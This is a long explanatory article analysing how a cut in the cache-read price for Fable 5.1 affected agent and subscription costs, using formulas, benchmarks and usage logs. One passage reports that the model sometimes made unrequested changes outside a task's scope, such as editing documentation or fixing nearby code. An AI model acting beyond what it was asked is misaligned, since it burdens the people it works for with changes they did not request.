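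The one-hour write is still better for people who take many long breaks. They pay the higher write price once, and each break then costs one read, compared with fifteen for the periodic method. For the same 200,000 tokens with Fable 5.1, the one-hour write became cheaper from the third 59-minute break onwards. It also doesn't depend on a timer, which can be expensive if set badly. In one of Khailo's tests, with a 30-minute pause, the reads were so far apart that the text had expired before each one. The customer paid the full write price every time, about four times the cost of doing nothing.

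Periodic reads also fill the provider's memory with conversations that nobody is using. Khailo expects that if enough customers do this, providers will start charging for storage time, as Google already does for one of its caches. Khailo made that argument when a read from Anthropic's cache cost a tenth of the input price. At a fortieth, customers have a considerably stronger incentive to keep idle conversations cached.

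## How a 75% price cut becomes a saving of 25% or 45%

Suppose a customer spent $100 on Fable 5, of which $40 went on cache reads. With Fable 5.1 the same cache reads cost $10 and everything else still cost $60, so the bill came to $70. The 75% cut saved this customer 30%, because it applied to only 40% of the bill. The same calculation works for anyone:

$$\text{saving} = 0.75 \times \text{share of the old bill that came from cache reads}$$

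The formula assumes that the customer uses the same tokens with both models. No other price changed, so nothing else enters into it.

Anthropic estimates that the 75% price cut saves 25% on typical workloads, which implies that cache reads made up a third of their cost on Fable 5. Its estimate of 45% for highly agentic work implies a share of 60%. Anthropic doesn't state these shares in words, but 60% fits its definition of highly agentic work. Every customer saves less than 75%, because an agent has to write text to the cache before reading it, and the customer also pays for output.

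The cut reduced cache reads' share of the bill from 33% to 11% in typical workloads and from 60% to 27% in highly agentic work. If Anthropic had made cache reads free, the saving on typical workloads would have been a third instead of a quarter.

### The bill for one agent

An example agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task. On each turn it generates 500 tokens and the tool it calls returns another 1,000, so each prompt is 1,500 tokens longer than the last. The agent writes everything to the five-minute cache and never has a cache miss.

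By the fiftieth turn, the prompt is 93,500 tokens long. The customer has paid to write each token to the cache once and to read it about 29 times on average.

| Fifty turns | Tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 2,744,000 | $2.74 | $0.69 |
| Cache writes | 93,500 | $1.17 | $1.17 |
| Output | 25,000 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Total | | $5.16 | $3.10 |

The last column is off by a cent because of rounding. Cache reads were 53% of the Fable 5 bill, so cutting their price by three quarters reduces the bill by 40%.

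The percentage depends heavily on how long the agent works:

| Turns | Cache reads (tokens) | Share of Fable 5 bill | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 234,000 | 26% | $0.90 | $0.73 | 19% |
| 50 | 2.7 million | 53% | $5.16 | $3.10 | 40% |
| 100 | 9.3 million | 67% | $13.86 | $6.92 | 50% |
| 200 | 33.5 million | 79% | $42.51 | $17.36 | 59% |
| 650 | 328 million | 92% | $357.06 | $110.77 | 69% |

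This agent's saving reaches Anthropic's 25% figure after 16 or 17 turns and its 45% figure after about 70. At 650 turns, when the prompt has almost filled the model's million-token limit, the saving is still a little under 75%. The four-turn repair of a failing test described earlier cost 56 cents with Fable 5 and 51 cents with Fable 5.1, a saving of about 10%.

At the current prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the fifty-turn job would cost $2.48, and cache reads would make up the same share of the bill as with Fable 5.1.

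An agent that reasons more gets a smaller percentage off. If it generated 2,000 tokens per turn instead of 500, the fifty-turn bill would fall from $11.60 to $8.21, or 29%. The customer would save more dollars than at 500 tokens per turn, because the agent also re-reads the extra reasoning, but the extra output, at $50 per million tokens, would add even more to the part of the bill that Anthropic didn't cut.

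### Why cache reads grow faster than the work

On its second turn the agent reads 20,000 tokens from the cache. On the third it reads 21,500, and on the fiftieth 92,000. If the starting prompt has S tokens and each turn adds g more, the total over n turns is

$$\text{cache reads} = (n-1)\,S + \frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2}\,g$$

The first part comes from re-reading the starting prompt on every turn after the first, so it grows linearly with the number of turns. The second part comes from re-reading everything the agent has added since. It grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, because a longer job has more added text and more turns on which to re-read it. With the numbers above, the second part is larger from turn 29 onward.

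Cache writes and output have no term that grows with the square of the number of turns. Going from 50 turns to 200 multiplies this agent's output by four and its cache writes by 3.4, but its cache reads by twelve. Cache reads therefore make up a larger share of the bill on longer jobs.

In *expensively quadratic*, exe.dev, the company behind the coding agent Shelley, breaks down a real conversation that cost $12.93. Cache reads already made up half of the total cost when the conversation reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. At the time, cache reads cost a tenth of the input price, as they did with Fable 5. A 75% cut like Fable 5.1's would have taken about 65% off the bill.

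In the worked example, each turn's cache writes and output together cost 4.4 cents with either model. With Fable 5, re-reading the conversation costs as much once the conversation reaches about 44,000 tokens. With Fable 5.1, that happens at 175,000 tokens, which this agent reaches only after more than a hundred turns.

#### Fewer turns for the same text

exe.dev adds a useful correction to the idea of squared growth. The cost of cache reads depends on the length of the conversation times the number of calls to the model, and two conversations of 100,000 tokens can involve very different numbers of calls. The company therefore considers it a mistake for agent software to refuse to return a large file in one piece. The agent is going to read the whole file anyway, and reading it in five calls means re-reading the rest of the conversation five times.

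Suppose the fifty-turn agent did the same work in 25 turns, with twice as much output and twice as many tool results in each turn. Its cache reads would fall from 2.7 million tokens to 1.3 million. The job would cost $3.71 with Fable 5 and $2.73 with Fable 5.1, a saving of 26% instead of 40%. A customer with a well-designed agent can therefore save a smaller percentage than one with a wasteful agent and still pay less.

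Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* describes a hypothetical agent that takes in more text, starting with 60,000 tokens and adding 5,500 per turn. Cache reads on Opus 5, which also cost a tenth of the input price, make up 45% of the agent's bill after 20 turns and 76% after 100. A 75% cut in the cache-read price would therefore lower those bills by 34% and 57%. Alderson also estimates that taking 10% fewer turns lowers the cost of a run by about 16%.

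Cheaper cache reads somewhat reduce the incentive to use fewer turns. If the 50-turn agent finished in 45 turns, its bill would be 13% lower at Fable 5's prices and 11% lower at Fable 5.1's.

### Summarising and trimming

Customers can also keep conversations short, most simply by starting a new one for each task. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* recommends this, and also suggests giving noisy jobs, such as searching a long log, to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. The main agent receives only the subagent's answer, so it never has to re-read the log. However, the customer also pays for the subagent's turns, and the subagent may have to read some files the main agent has already seen, so using one for a small job only adds cost.

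For a single long task, the usual method is compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude can write the summary when the customer's software requests it or when the prompt reaches a set length. Besides reducing cost, compaction keeps a conversation within the model's context limit and helps maintain the quality of replies, which tends to fall as a conversation gets longer.

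Suppose the 200-turn agent stops after turns 50, 100 and 150 to write a 5,000-token summary. After each summary, it continues with its original 20,000 tokens plus the summary, and writes both to the cache again. This cuts its cache reads from 33.5 million tokens to 12 million.

| 200 turns | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Saving from the price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without summaries | $42.51 | $17.36 | 59% |
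| With three summaries | $22.67 | $13.67 | 40% |

With summaries, the price cut saves the same percentage as for the fifty-turn agent, because the job is in effect four fifty-turn jobs. Total cache reads then grow roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

The table also shows that the cut made summarising less valuable. Three summaries saved almost $20 with Fable 5 but less than $4 with Fable 5.1. A summary can leave out something the agent needs later, and if the agent has to reopen several files, that can use up much of a $4 saving. Customers who had set their agents to summarise early and often to save money on Fable 5 had reason to summarise less on Fable 5.1.

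Trimming removes selected text and leaves the rest unchanged. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rule-based ways to clear old tool results and reasoning. Like any edit to earlier text, this causes a cache miss. If an agent clears 30,000 tokens of old tool results that have 30,000 newer tokens after them, rewriting the newer tokens to the cache costs 37.5 cents with either model. Shorter prompts recover that cost after 12 turns with Fable 5 and 49 turns with Fable 5.1.

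Software can avoid the rewrite by shortening tool results before they enter the conversation, but this doesn't reliably save money either. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested several programs that do this with Claude Code on paired coding tasks. The most aggressive one removed 38.4% of the tool-output tokens, but the bill rose by 6.8%. When the model needed something the program had removed, it could search again or take extra turns, and each extra turn re-read the whole conversation.

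There was also little to save in those experiments, because tool results accounted for only 3.3% of the cost. The agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions made up 92% of the text it read from the cache. But the runs were short, averaging about 4.5 turns in the main experiment, and far more tool results can accumulate in a session of several hundred turns.

### How Anthropic measured the two savings

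Anthropic's two estimates come from four weeks of usage in August 2026 and compare the cost of the same workloads on both models.

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, so it wasn't generally available during those four weeks. Anthropic most likely took August's Fable 5 usage and recalculated the bill with the lower cache-read price. The company attributes the saving entirely to that price, and its chart divides the cost into only cache reads and all other tokens. However, some partners had early access to Fable 5.1, and Anthropic doesn't say whether their usage counted.

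If the inference is right, the estimates accurately reflect the effect of the price cut but don't include any change in how many tokens the new model uses for the same task. A customer who switched could then save more or less than the chart suggests.

The "typical" saving of 25% is a single figure for several products combined, so a customer can't tell much from it about how savings vary. Suppose half the spending came from short questions with no cache reads and the other half from agents with two thirds of their cost in cache reads. Total spending would fall by 25%, but the short questions would cost the same as before and the agents would cost 50% less. Anthropic hasn't published the actual distribution of savings.

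#### Lower effort is a separate saving

Both estimates apply to default effort. Anthropic separately claims that Fable 5.1 at low or medium effort gets results similar to or better than Fable 5's at a much lower cost. Some of that saving comes from the model doing less work per task, so the 25% is not an estimate of the saving at those settings.

*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, gives figures that separate the two effects. On CursorBench 3.2, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. At Fable 5's prices, Fable 5.1 would still have cost about 40% less.

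So a job that cost $100 with Fable 5 at high effort would have cost about $60 with Fable 5.1 at low effort and the old prices, and about $33 after the price cut. The cut reduced the $60 by roughly 44%. Since it lowered only the price of cache reads, by 75%, cache reads would have made up nearly 60% of the $60, about the same share as in Anthropic's highly agentic workload.

### What usage logs show

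In *Two Meters*, the blogger paddo (2026) priced every turn in ten days of Claude Code logs at API list rates. Over 8,002 turns with Fable 5, cache reads made up 67% of the cost, cache writes about 20% and output 12%. The 1,245 turns with Fable 5.1 cost an average of $0.26 each. At Fable 5's cache-read price, they would have averaged $0.45, so the cut saved about 43%, close to Anthropic's upper estimate.

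The 67% share implies a saving of 50%, which differs from the 43% saving because the two figures describe different sets of turns. At the old price, cache reads would have been about 57% of the cost of the Fable 5.1 turns, given the 43% saving. In both sets the agent read roughly a quarter of a million cached tokens per turn. The Fable 5.1 turns had somewhat more output and, by subtraction, more cache writes or other new input (about 14 cents per turn, compared with 9 cents for Fable 5).

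The drop from $0.42, the average cost of a Fable 5 turn, to $0.26 is 38%, but it reflects differences in usage as well as the lower price. Repricing the same turns isolates the effect of the cut. However, paddo published on 3 September, so the Fable 5.1 sample is small and covers only one person's first days with the model.

Logs from other Claude models indicate the rough range. The models in the following studies had the same price ratios as Fable 5, so cache reads would have made up the same share of Fable 5's bill for the same tokens.

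In the short runs that Weinberger and Hozez studied, cache reads were 35% of the cost and cache writes were 44%. Those shares imply a saving of about 27%, which is close to Anthropic's figure for typical work.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) ran the same 80 coding tasks with Opus 4.8 in two kinds of agent software. With Anthropic's own agent kit, cache reads were 58% of the cost, so a 75% cut in their price would save about 43%. With deepagents, which works with models from several companies, cache reads were 65% of the cost and the implied saving was 49%. The median session with deepagents made about twice as many tool calls, which fits exe.dev's point about calls. Both shares are approximate because usage records were missing for 58 runs on the Anthropic account. That account's balance fell by $989, but the recorded usage explains only about $700.

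The highest cache-read share comes from one developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) covers 28 days of the developer's Claude Code use with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, including unattended sessions. Cache reads accounted for $7,601 of the $8,785 bill, or 87%, which implies a saving of about 65%. The developer used maximum reasoning effort, which normally makes output a larger part of the bill. But the average request had about 480,000 prompt tokens and only about 630 output tokens, so cache reads, even at a tenth of the input price, cost far more than output.

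That is well above Anthropic's "up to approximately 45%". The company's figure is probably an average for a broad group of agentic workloads, and a customer whose conversations run for hundreds of turns can save more.

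## Why a finished task can cost more or less than before

A price cut lowers the bill for a given number of tokens, but a new model rarely uses the same number as the old one. Anthropic's estimates of 25% and 45% most likely don't account for this difference. Testers who compared both models on the same tasks found that finishing them with the new model cost anywhere from 54% less to 20% more.

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the 20% increase. The firm helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5.1 before its release and published its findings on launch day. With both models at max effort, a task in its Intelligence Index cost $3.76 with Fable 5.1 and $3.14 with Fable 5. Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 and scored higher on the index, at 66 compared with 62.

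Anthropic estimated how the new price would affect ordinary use at default effort, while Artificial Analysis measured the whole cost of a task at the most expensive setting. LeMagIT's *Fable 5.1* (2026), an article in the French trade press, therefore goes too far in presenting these test results as the opposite of the savings Anthropic promised.

### Separating the price from the usage

Artificial Analysis estimates that the cheaper cache reads saved about $1.40 per task. Without the cut, Fable 5.1 would have cost about $5.16, which makes it possible to split the 20% increase into two parts:

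$$\frac{3.76}{3.14}=\frac{5.16}{3.14}\times\frac{3.76}{5.16}\approx 1.64\times 0.73\approx 1.20$$

The factor of 1.64 compares the two models at the same prices, so it measures Fable 5.1's heavier token use. The factor of 0.73 compares the cost of the same tokens at the old and new prices. Heavier use added about $2.00 to the cost of a task, and the price cut offset $1.40 of that.

The price cut by itself saved 27%, close to Anthropic's figure of 25% for typical workloads. The cost per task still went up because of the extra tokens.

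A 75% cut that saves $1.40 must have applied to about $1.87 of cache reads, or 36% of the $5.16 that a task at max effort would have cost without the cut. Even with free cache reads, the task would have cost about $3.29, still more than with Fable 5.

#### What each effort level cost

Max is an unusual setting, and Fable 5.1 was much cheaper below it. On launch day, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 65 at xhigh effort for $2.72 per task, so the last point on the index cost another $1.04. The firm later revised its figures slightly. Bray (2026), in *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5*, an article for the web-data company Firecrawl, gives the revised costs for all five levels:

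| Model and effort level | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, low | 58 | $0.77 |
| Fable 5.1, medium | 60 | $1.00 |
| Fable 5.1, high | 62 | $1.43 |
| Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | $2.65 |
| Fable 5.1, max | 66 | $3.69 |
| Fable 5, max | 62 | $3.14 |

At high effort, the default for developers, Fable 5.1 matched Fable 5's max-effort score for less than half the cost. A customer who kept the setting at max paid 18% more than with Fable 5 (20% on the launch-day figures) and got a better result. Both comparisons are fair, but the high-effort one is more useful to someone who was already satisfied with Fable 5's work.

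The index is an average, so a customer still has to check that the cheaper setting is good enough for the work in question.

Running the index took 13.1 million output tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at max, an elevenfold increase, but the cost per task rose less than fivefold. The bill also covers reading the task and its materials, which the model has to do at any effort setting.

### A coding test in which the cost fell by half

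Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, got a very different result. Its *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports that a task on FrontierCode, its own benchmark, cost $5.84 with Fable 5 and $2.68 with Fable 5.1, both at medium effort. The score rose slightly, from 62.8 to 63.6.

FrontierCode tests whether an agent can write code that a software project's maintainers would accept. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers contributed to it, and each task took about 40 hours of work. This comparison uses FrontierCode 1.1 Extended, which has 150 tasks based on real changes to open-source software.

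For each task, the agent gets a copy of the project and a description of one issue, then works without human help until it submits a change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with Fable 5.1, says that hidden tests check whether the code works, while a weighted list of criteria covers its quality. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, adds that a submission gets zero if it fails any essential criterion, and that scores are averages over five runs. An agent therefore can't score well by stopping early with a cheap but broken solution.

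Cognition also worked out what Fable 5.1 would have cost at the old cache-read price, and what the same tasks cost with Opus 5:

| Cost per task at medium effort | Fable 5.1, old cache-read price | Fable 5.1, actual price | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | $3.08 | $0.77 | $2.31 |
| Other input | $0.84 | $0.84 | $0.54 |
| Output | $1.07 | $1.07 | $0.66 |
| Total | $4.99 | $2.68 | $3.51 |

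At the same prices, Fable 5.1 cost about 15% less per task than Fable 5 because it used tokens more economically. The price cut then lowered the remaining cost by 46%. Of the $3.16 saved per task, 85 cents came from the change of model and $2.31 from the price cut.

A typical task involved about 3 million tokens of cache reads and 21,000 tokens of output. After the cut, output cost 200 times as much per token as cache reads, but the total costs of the two were fairly close.

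Token prices can be a misleading guide to the cost of a task. Opus 5's input and output tokens cost half as much as Fable 5.1's, but it read about 4.5 million tokens from the cache per task, at twice Fable 5.1's price. Fable 5.1 cost 24% less per task than Opus 5 after the cut, but would have cost 42% more at the old cache-read price.

That order doesn't hold everywhere. On the Artificial Analysis index, Opus 5 at max effort scored 63 and cost $2.34 per task, less than Fable 5.1 at xhigh or max effort. But Fable 5.1 at high effort scored within a point of Opus 5 and cost $1.43 per task.

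Cognition designed the benchmark and sells an agent that runs on Claude models, so its results deserve some caution. Anthropic's report gives the same score for Fable 5.1 and a cost reduction of roughly half at medium effort, but it uses the same benchmark and isn't an independent check.

Cognition told Devin users to expect savings of 10% to 25% on real work, also much less than 54%. It doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that Devin can use Fable for planning and review and give the rest of the work to cheaper models, whose prices didn't change.

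### How the results fit together

In a test described in Bray's article, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each built the same small meeting planner twice at high effort. The average cost per build was nearly the same, at $6.88 with Fable 5 and $7.00 with Fable 5.1. With either model, the agents took 32 turns on average and read about 2.1 million tokens from the cache, but Fable 5.1 produced 34% more output.

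At the old price, those cache reads would have added $1.58 to the Fable 5.1 builds. All three tests can therefore go through the same calculation:

| Test and effort level | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1, old price | Fable 5.1, actual price | Effect of usage | Effect of price cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, max | $3.14 | $5.16 | $3.76 | +64% | −27% |
| Bray, high | $6.88 | $8.58 | $7.00 | +25% | −18% |
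| Cognition, medium | $5.84 | $4.99 | $2.68 | −15% | −46% |

The price cut reduced the cost in every row, by an amount that depends on cache reads' share of the bill. Usage went up in two tests and down in one. Bray's two builds per model are too few to establish a difference of a few per cent, so the result is best read as a draw.

There is also a simple rule for when a task gets more expensive. Let s be cache reads' share of the new model's bill at the old price. The task costs more than before if usage, valued at the old prices, grows by more than a factor of

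$$u=\frac{1}{1-0.75s}$$

With the 36% cache-read share in the Artificial Analysis tests, usage could grow to 1.37 times its previous level before the saving disappeared, but it grew to 1.64 times. With the 62% share in Cognition's test, usage could have grown to 1.86 times. If a task has no cache reads, any extra tokens make it more expensive.

Caching accounted for the $1.40 saving in Artificial Analysis's tests, so Bray can't be right to explain the firm's result by saying that its evaluations use almost no caching. According to Artificial Analysis, the saving came mostly from its agentic tests. The firm also uses tests that need only a single reply to each question, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. In those tests, longer reasoning is billed at the full output price, and cheaper cache reads offset little or none of that cost.

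Effort level alone doesn't explain the pattern either. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 cost less than Fable 5 at every effort level, by about half from low to high and by about 30% at xhigh and max. If the 62% share also applied at max effort, a 30% saving would mean that usage grew by about 30%. Usage also grew in Artificial Analysis's tests, but on FrontierCode's long coding tasks the price cut would have more than offset the increase.

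Anthropic's report also shows a lower cost on CursorBench, a benchmark of coding tasks typical of work in the code editor Cursor. At max effort, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4%, compared with 70.5% for Fable 5, at a little over half the cost, as measured by Cursor. A developer running long coding jobs therefore had less reason to worry about the 20% increase than someone using max effort for single difficult questions.

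### Where the extra tokens come from

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for developers, describes several behaviors that make the model use more tokens than a task needs. Some appear only at the highest effort levels, and others depend on the kind of task.

#### Writing a document twice

At xhigh and especially max effort, Fable 5.1 could reason for longer before replying. If asked for a long document, it might draft much of the text in its reasoning and then write it again in the answer. The customer paid the output price for both versions, so a full hidden draft of an 8,000-token report added 40 cents.

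Bray's measurements fit this description, though they come from only three prompts without tools. At max effort, Fable 5.1 used 6,725 tokens of reasoning and 3,301 of visible text, compared with 4,205 and 3,522 for Fable 5. Its answers were 6% shorter, but it generated 30% more output in total.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Bray ran the same set of prompts twice without changing anything, and the ratio between the two models rose from 1.10 to 1.37. In another case, three runs of one prompt on the same model each produced between 2,744 and 3,980 tokens. A difference of 10% or 20% on a handful of prompts could easily be chance.

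Anthropic recommends high effort for long documents. For customers who want a higher effort level, it supplies a note to add to the request. The note says that reasoning and reply share one length limit and that the model shouldn't compose the whole text twice. Asking for a shorter answer wouldn't reduce token use as much, because most of the extra tokens are in the reasoning.

#### Rewriting whole files

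Fable 5.1 was more likely than Fable 5 to rewrite an entire text file when a small edit would do. The finished file is usually the same, but the rewrite costs more. Changing one line in a 4,000-token file might take 100 output tokens as an edit, which cost half a cent, or 4,000 as a rewrite, which cost 20 cents. The rewritten text then stays in the conversation, so the customer also pays to store it and read it again.

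In the logs that paddo analysed, whole-file writes made up 44% of file operations with Fable 5.1 and 16% with Fable 5. Some of the difference is not due to the model, because the work on two of the days involved creating new files, which always counts as a full write.

In the same logs, Fable 5.1 produced 1,207 output tokens per turn, compared with 990 for Fable 5. The extra 217 tokens cost about a cent per turn, far less than the 19 cents saved by the lower cache-read price. These are costs per turn, though, and the logs don't show whether Fable 5.1 needed more or fewer turns to finish a job.

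Anthropic says that a two-sentence instruction asking for targeted edits makes Fable 5.1 behave like Fable 5 on small and medium changes.

#### One tool call at a time

When a request lists several things to look up, Fable 5.1 normally makes all the lookups in one turn. In coding and computer-use loops, where the task only implies what to look up next, it might make them one at a time. Each additional turn means reading the conversation again, although the answer is no worse.

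Suppose an agent with 100,000 tokens in its cache opens four files over four turns instead of all in one turn. The three additional turns cost 7.5 cents in cache reads on Fable 5.1, and would have cost 30 cents at the old price. The price cut reduced the cost of this habit more directly than that of any other in the guide. Double drafts and whole-file rewrites consist mainly of output, whose price did not change.

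#### Doing more than the task requires

When a request was open-ended, Fable 5.1 sometimes fixed nearby code, handled cases nobody had mentioned, or added more test files than the change needed. Anthropic reports that telling the model to leave out these extras reduced them substantially, with no measurable effect on how often it completed the task.

This tendency also affected the FrontierCode scores. The benchmark penalises any change to a file outside the task's scope, even a useful one. At higher effort levels, Fable 5.1's code passed more correctness tests, but it also made more unrequested changes, such as editing a documentation page. Its overall score therefore peaked at medium effort. Fable 5's score kept rising up to xhigh effort, where it reached 64.9%, slightly above Fable 5.1's best.

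So a customer who values small, tidy changes could have paid more for high effort and got a worse result. Someone who welcomes extra documentation might not consider the result worse, but the benchmark's scoring can't reflect that.

### Similar results at lower effort

At launch, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5.1 at low or medium effort could match or beat Fable 5 for much less money. The most striking support comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, a Stanford-led set of 70 scientific research tasks written by scientists. An agent works through each task on the command line, and hidden tests check the files it produces. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*, a guide from Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, reports that on Anthropic's chart Fable 5.1 at low effort solved about 26% of the tasks for roughly $11 each, while Fable 5 at max effort solved 24.7% for roughly $44 each.

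The difference in score means little, because Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points for each model. But the fourfold difference in cost is too large to dismiss, even though Claude Fast read the dollar figures off a chart. At high effort, Fable 5.1 solved about 40% of the tasks for around $20. At max effort, it solved 52.6%, more than twice as many as Fable 5.

This was also the benchmark on which Fable 5.1 improved most, so it is a favourable example. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.1 scored 58 at low effort and 60 at medium, and needed high effort to match Fable 5's score of 62 at max. Anthropic's prompting guide is more cautious than the announcement, saying that results at medium effort "roughly match" Fable 5 at lower cost and advising developers to test each level on their own work.

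The guide also warns that the same effort level involves different amounts of reasoning on different models. Cognition compared medium with medium, which shows what happens when a customer switches models without changing the setting. Comparing settings that produce equally good results is a better way to find the cheapest option.

#### Paying for failed attempts

Cost per task includes failed attempts. Dividing it by the success rate gives the cost per solved task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, that is about $42 for Fable 5.1 at low effort, $50 for Fable 5.1 at high effort, and $178 for Fable 5 at max effort.

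Low effort looks slightly better than high effort on that measure, but a customer can't rely on retrying failed tasks at low effort until they succeed. Anthropic found that on two thirds of these tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Repeated attempts at low effort would therefore mostly fail on the same hard tasks, some of which the model could solve at higher effort.

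At lower effort, the model can also skip needed work. Fable 5.1 at low effort was less likely than Fable 5 to use a search tool and more likely to answer from memory, which is a problem for questions about recent events. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends a higher effort level if the model skips a file, doesn't run the tests or abandons a refactor (a reorganisation of existing code) partway through. If a developer spends half an hour repairing the result, that time is worth far more than the dollar or two saved on tokens.

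However, customers could raise the level for a difficult step within a job without losing the cache.

### Costs on the newer index

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests in its index, so the new results shouldn't be compared with those from September. Version 5.0 combines nine evaluations, many of them long agentic tasks. On that version, Fable 5.1 at low effort scored 38 and cost $4.47 per task. On the older index, it scored 58 and cost $0.77 per task with the same setting. The model's list prices hadn't changed, so the difference comes from the tests.

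On the newer index, Fable 5.1 scored 50 at xhigh effort and 49 at max, so the highest setting no longer had its small lead. The most expensive of its five settings cost about $13 per task.

Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, repeats the September pattern on a larger scale. Each of its token prices is 20% lower than Fable 5.1's, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a score of 65 and a cost of $26.54 per task, about twice that of Fable 5.1's most expensive setting. At Fable 5.1's prices, the same work would have cost about $33.

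## Which customers get the saving

Anthropic cut the price only for usage it bills by the token, so a company running an agent through the API paid less from the first day. Someone running the same agent on a flat monthly subscription still paid the same fee and, by some accounts, ran out of allowance sooner.

### Customers who pay by the token

The lower price also applied on the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic's rate card lists Fable 5.1 cache reads at $0.25. Amazon's cloud business offered the model from launch day (AWS, 2026). On Bedrock and Vertex AI, customers who wanted their data to stay in a particular region paid 10% more for every kind of token, so their cache reads cost $0.275. Only Anthropic and Vertex AI offered the half-price batch rate for Fable 5.1.

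The cut also applied to companies on Anthropic's usage-based Enterprise plan. ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, a price tracker, listed that plan in August at $20 per seat per month plus usage at API rates. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts the average cost of Claude Code in enterprises at $150 to $250 per developer per month. That average covers all Claude models, and the September cut lowered only the Fable part of a bill. For a developer with $200 of monthly usage, half of it typical work on Fable 5, a company would have saved about $25, or 11% of the developer's total bill including the seat fee.

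Individual subscribers who have used up their plan's allowance, or who want a model their plan doesn't include, can also pay by the token with prepaid usage credits. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, credits pay for usage at standard API rates, so the same balance bought more usage after the cut. In the earlier example of a fifty-turn agent, $100 of credits covered 19 jobs with Fable 5 and 32 with Fable 5.1.

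### What a subscription included

A subscription buys an allowance, and most paid plans limit it in two ways: one limit resets every five hours and the other every week. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the Fable models use up the weekly limit faster than other Claude models do. In September 2026 the rules were:

| Plan | Monthly price | Use of Fable 5.1 | Cheaper cache reads |
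|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | None | – |
| Pro | $20 | Usage credits only | Yes |
| Team, standard seat | $25 | Usage credits only | Yes |
| Max | $100 or $200 | Up to half the weekly limit, then credits | On credits only |
| Team, premium seat | $125 | Up to half the weekly limit, then credits | On credits only |
| Enterprise, usage-based | $20 plus usage | API rates | Yes |

Fable use was capped at half of the normal weekly limit and counted toward that limit, so a Max subscriber who had already used 70% of the week's limit on Opus had 30% left for Fable.

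The price cut lowered what subscribers paid for Fable 5.1 through credits, but it didn't affect monthly fees or included usage. Pro subscribers got the lower price on every Fable 5.1 request because their plan didn't include the model, while Max subscribers got it only after using up their allowance. Notebookcheck's *Claude Fable 5.1 is not included in your Pro subscription* overlooks credits when it says that the cut applied only to the developer API and not to subscriptions.

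#### The dispute in July

These rules go back to an argument over Fable 5. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reported that Anthropic would remove the model from its subscriptions on 8 July, a week after it returned from a suspension that followed US export restrictions. After that, only customers who paid by use would have access. Subscribers objected, and Anthropic moved the date to 12 July and then to 19 July. Until then, subscribers could use up to half their weekly limit on Fable 5.

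Anthropic originally planned to remove Fable from subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity. According to the blogger Willison (2026), it wanted a better idea of demand and of its available capacity before it committed to keeping the model cheap for subscribers. It later dropped the plan. From 20 July, Max plans and premium Team seats permanently kept the model at half the weekly limit, while Pro plans and standard Team seats moved to credits. Anthropic compensated Pro and standard Team customers with a one-time $100 credit that they could spend on any model (*Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*), but didn't repeat the offer for Fable 5.1.

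Willison's *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* credits the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* also considers competition the likely reason. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the changing dates to unexpectedly high demand.

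### Reports of limits that ran out in minutes

Two days after Fable 5.1 came out, the summary of a long Reddit thread about it said that Max subscribers were using up the five-hour limit "in as little as 15-20 minutes". paddo found at least six separate reports in the thread. One person had used 40% of a week's Fable allowance in two hours, and another had used up the five-hour limit in half an hour in a new chat. A complaint thread mostly attracts people with complaints, so these anecdotes don't show how common the problem was.

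The most careful report came from a user with two accounts on the $200 plan. Five subagents working at high effort used up a window's allowance in 16 minutes, and eight subagents used one up in 8 minutes. Because subagents work in parallel, those runs represent up to 80 and 64 minutes of work by a single agent. The user estimated that an allowance now lasted a third to a quarter as long as it had the day before, but both runs used Fable 5.1, so they can't confirm that ratio.

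The end of a promotion may also have confused people who compared their weekly limits with those of the summer. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50% until 19 August. Subscribers then lost a third of the weekly allowance they had got used to, two weeks before the new model arrived. The promotion never applied to the five-hour limit, so it can't explain why people reached that limit within minutes.

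#### How a cheaper model can use up a plan faster

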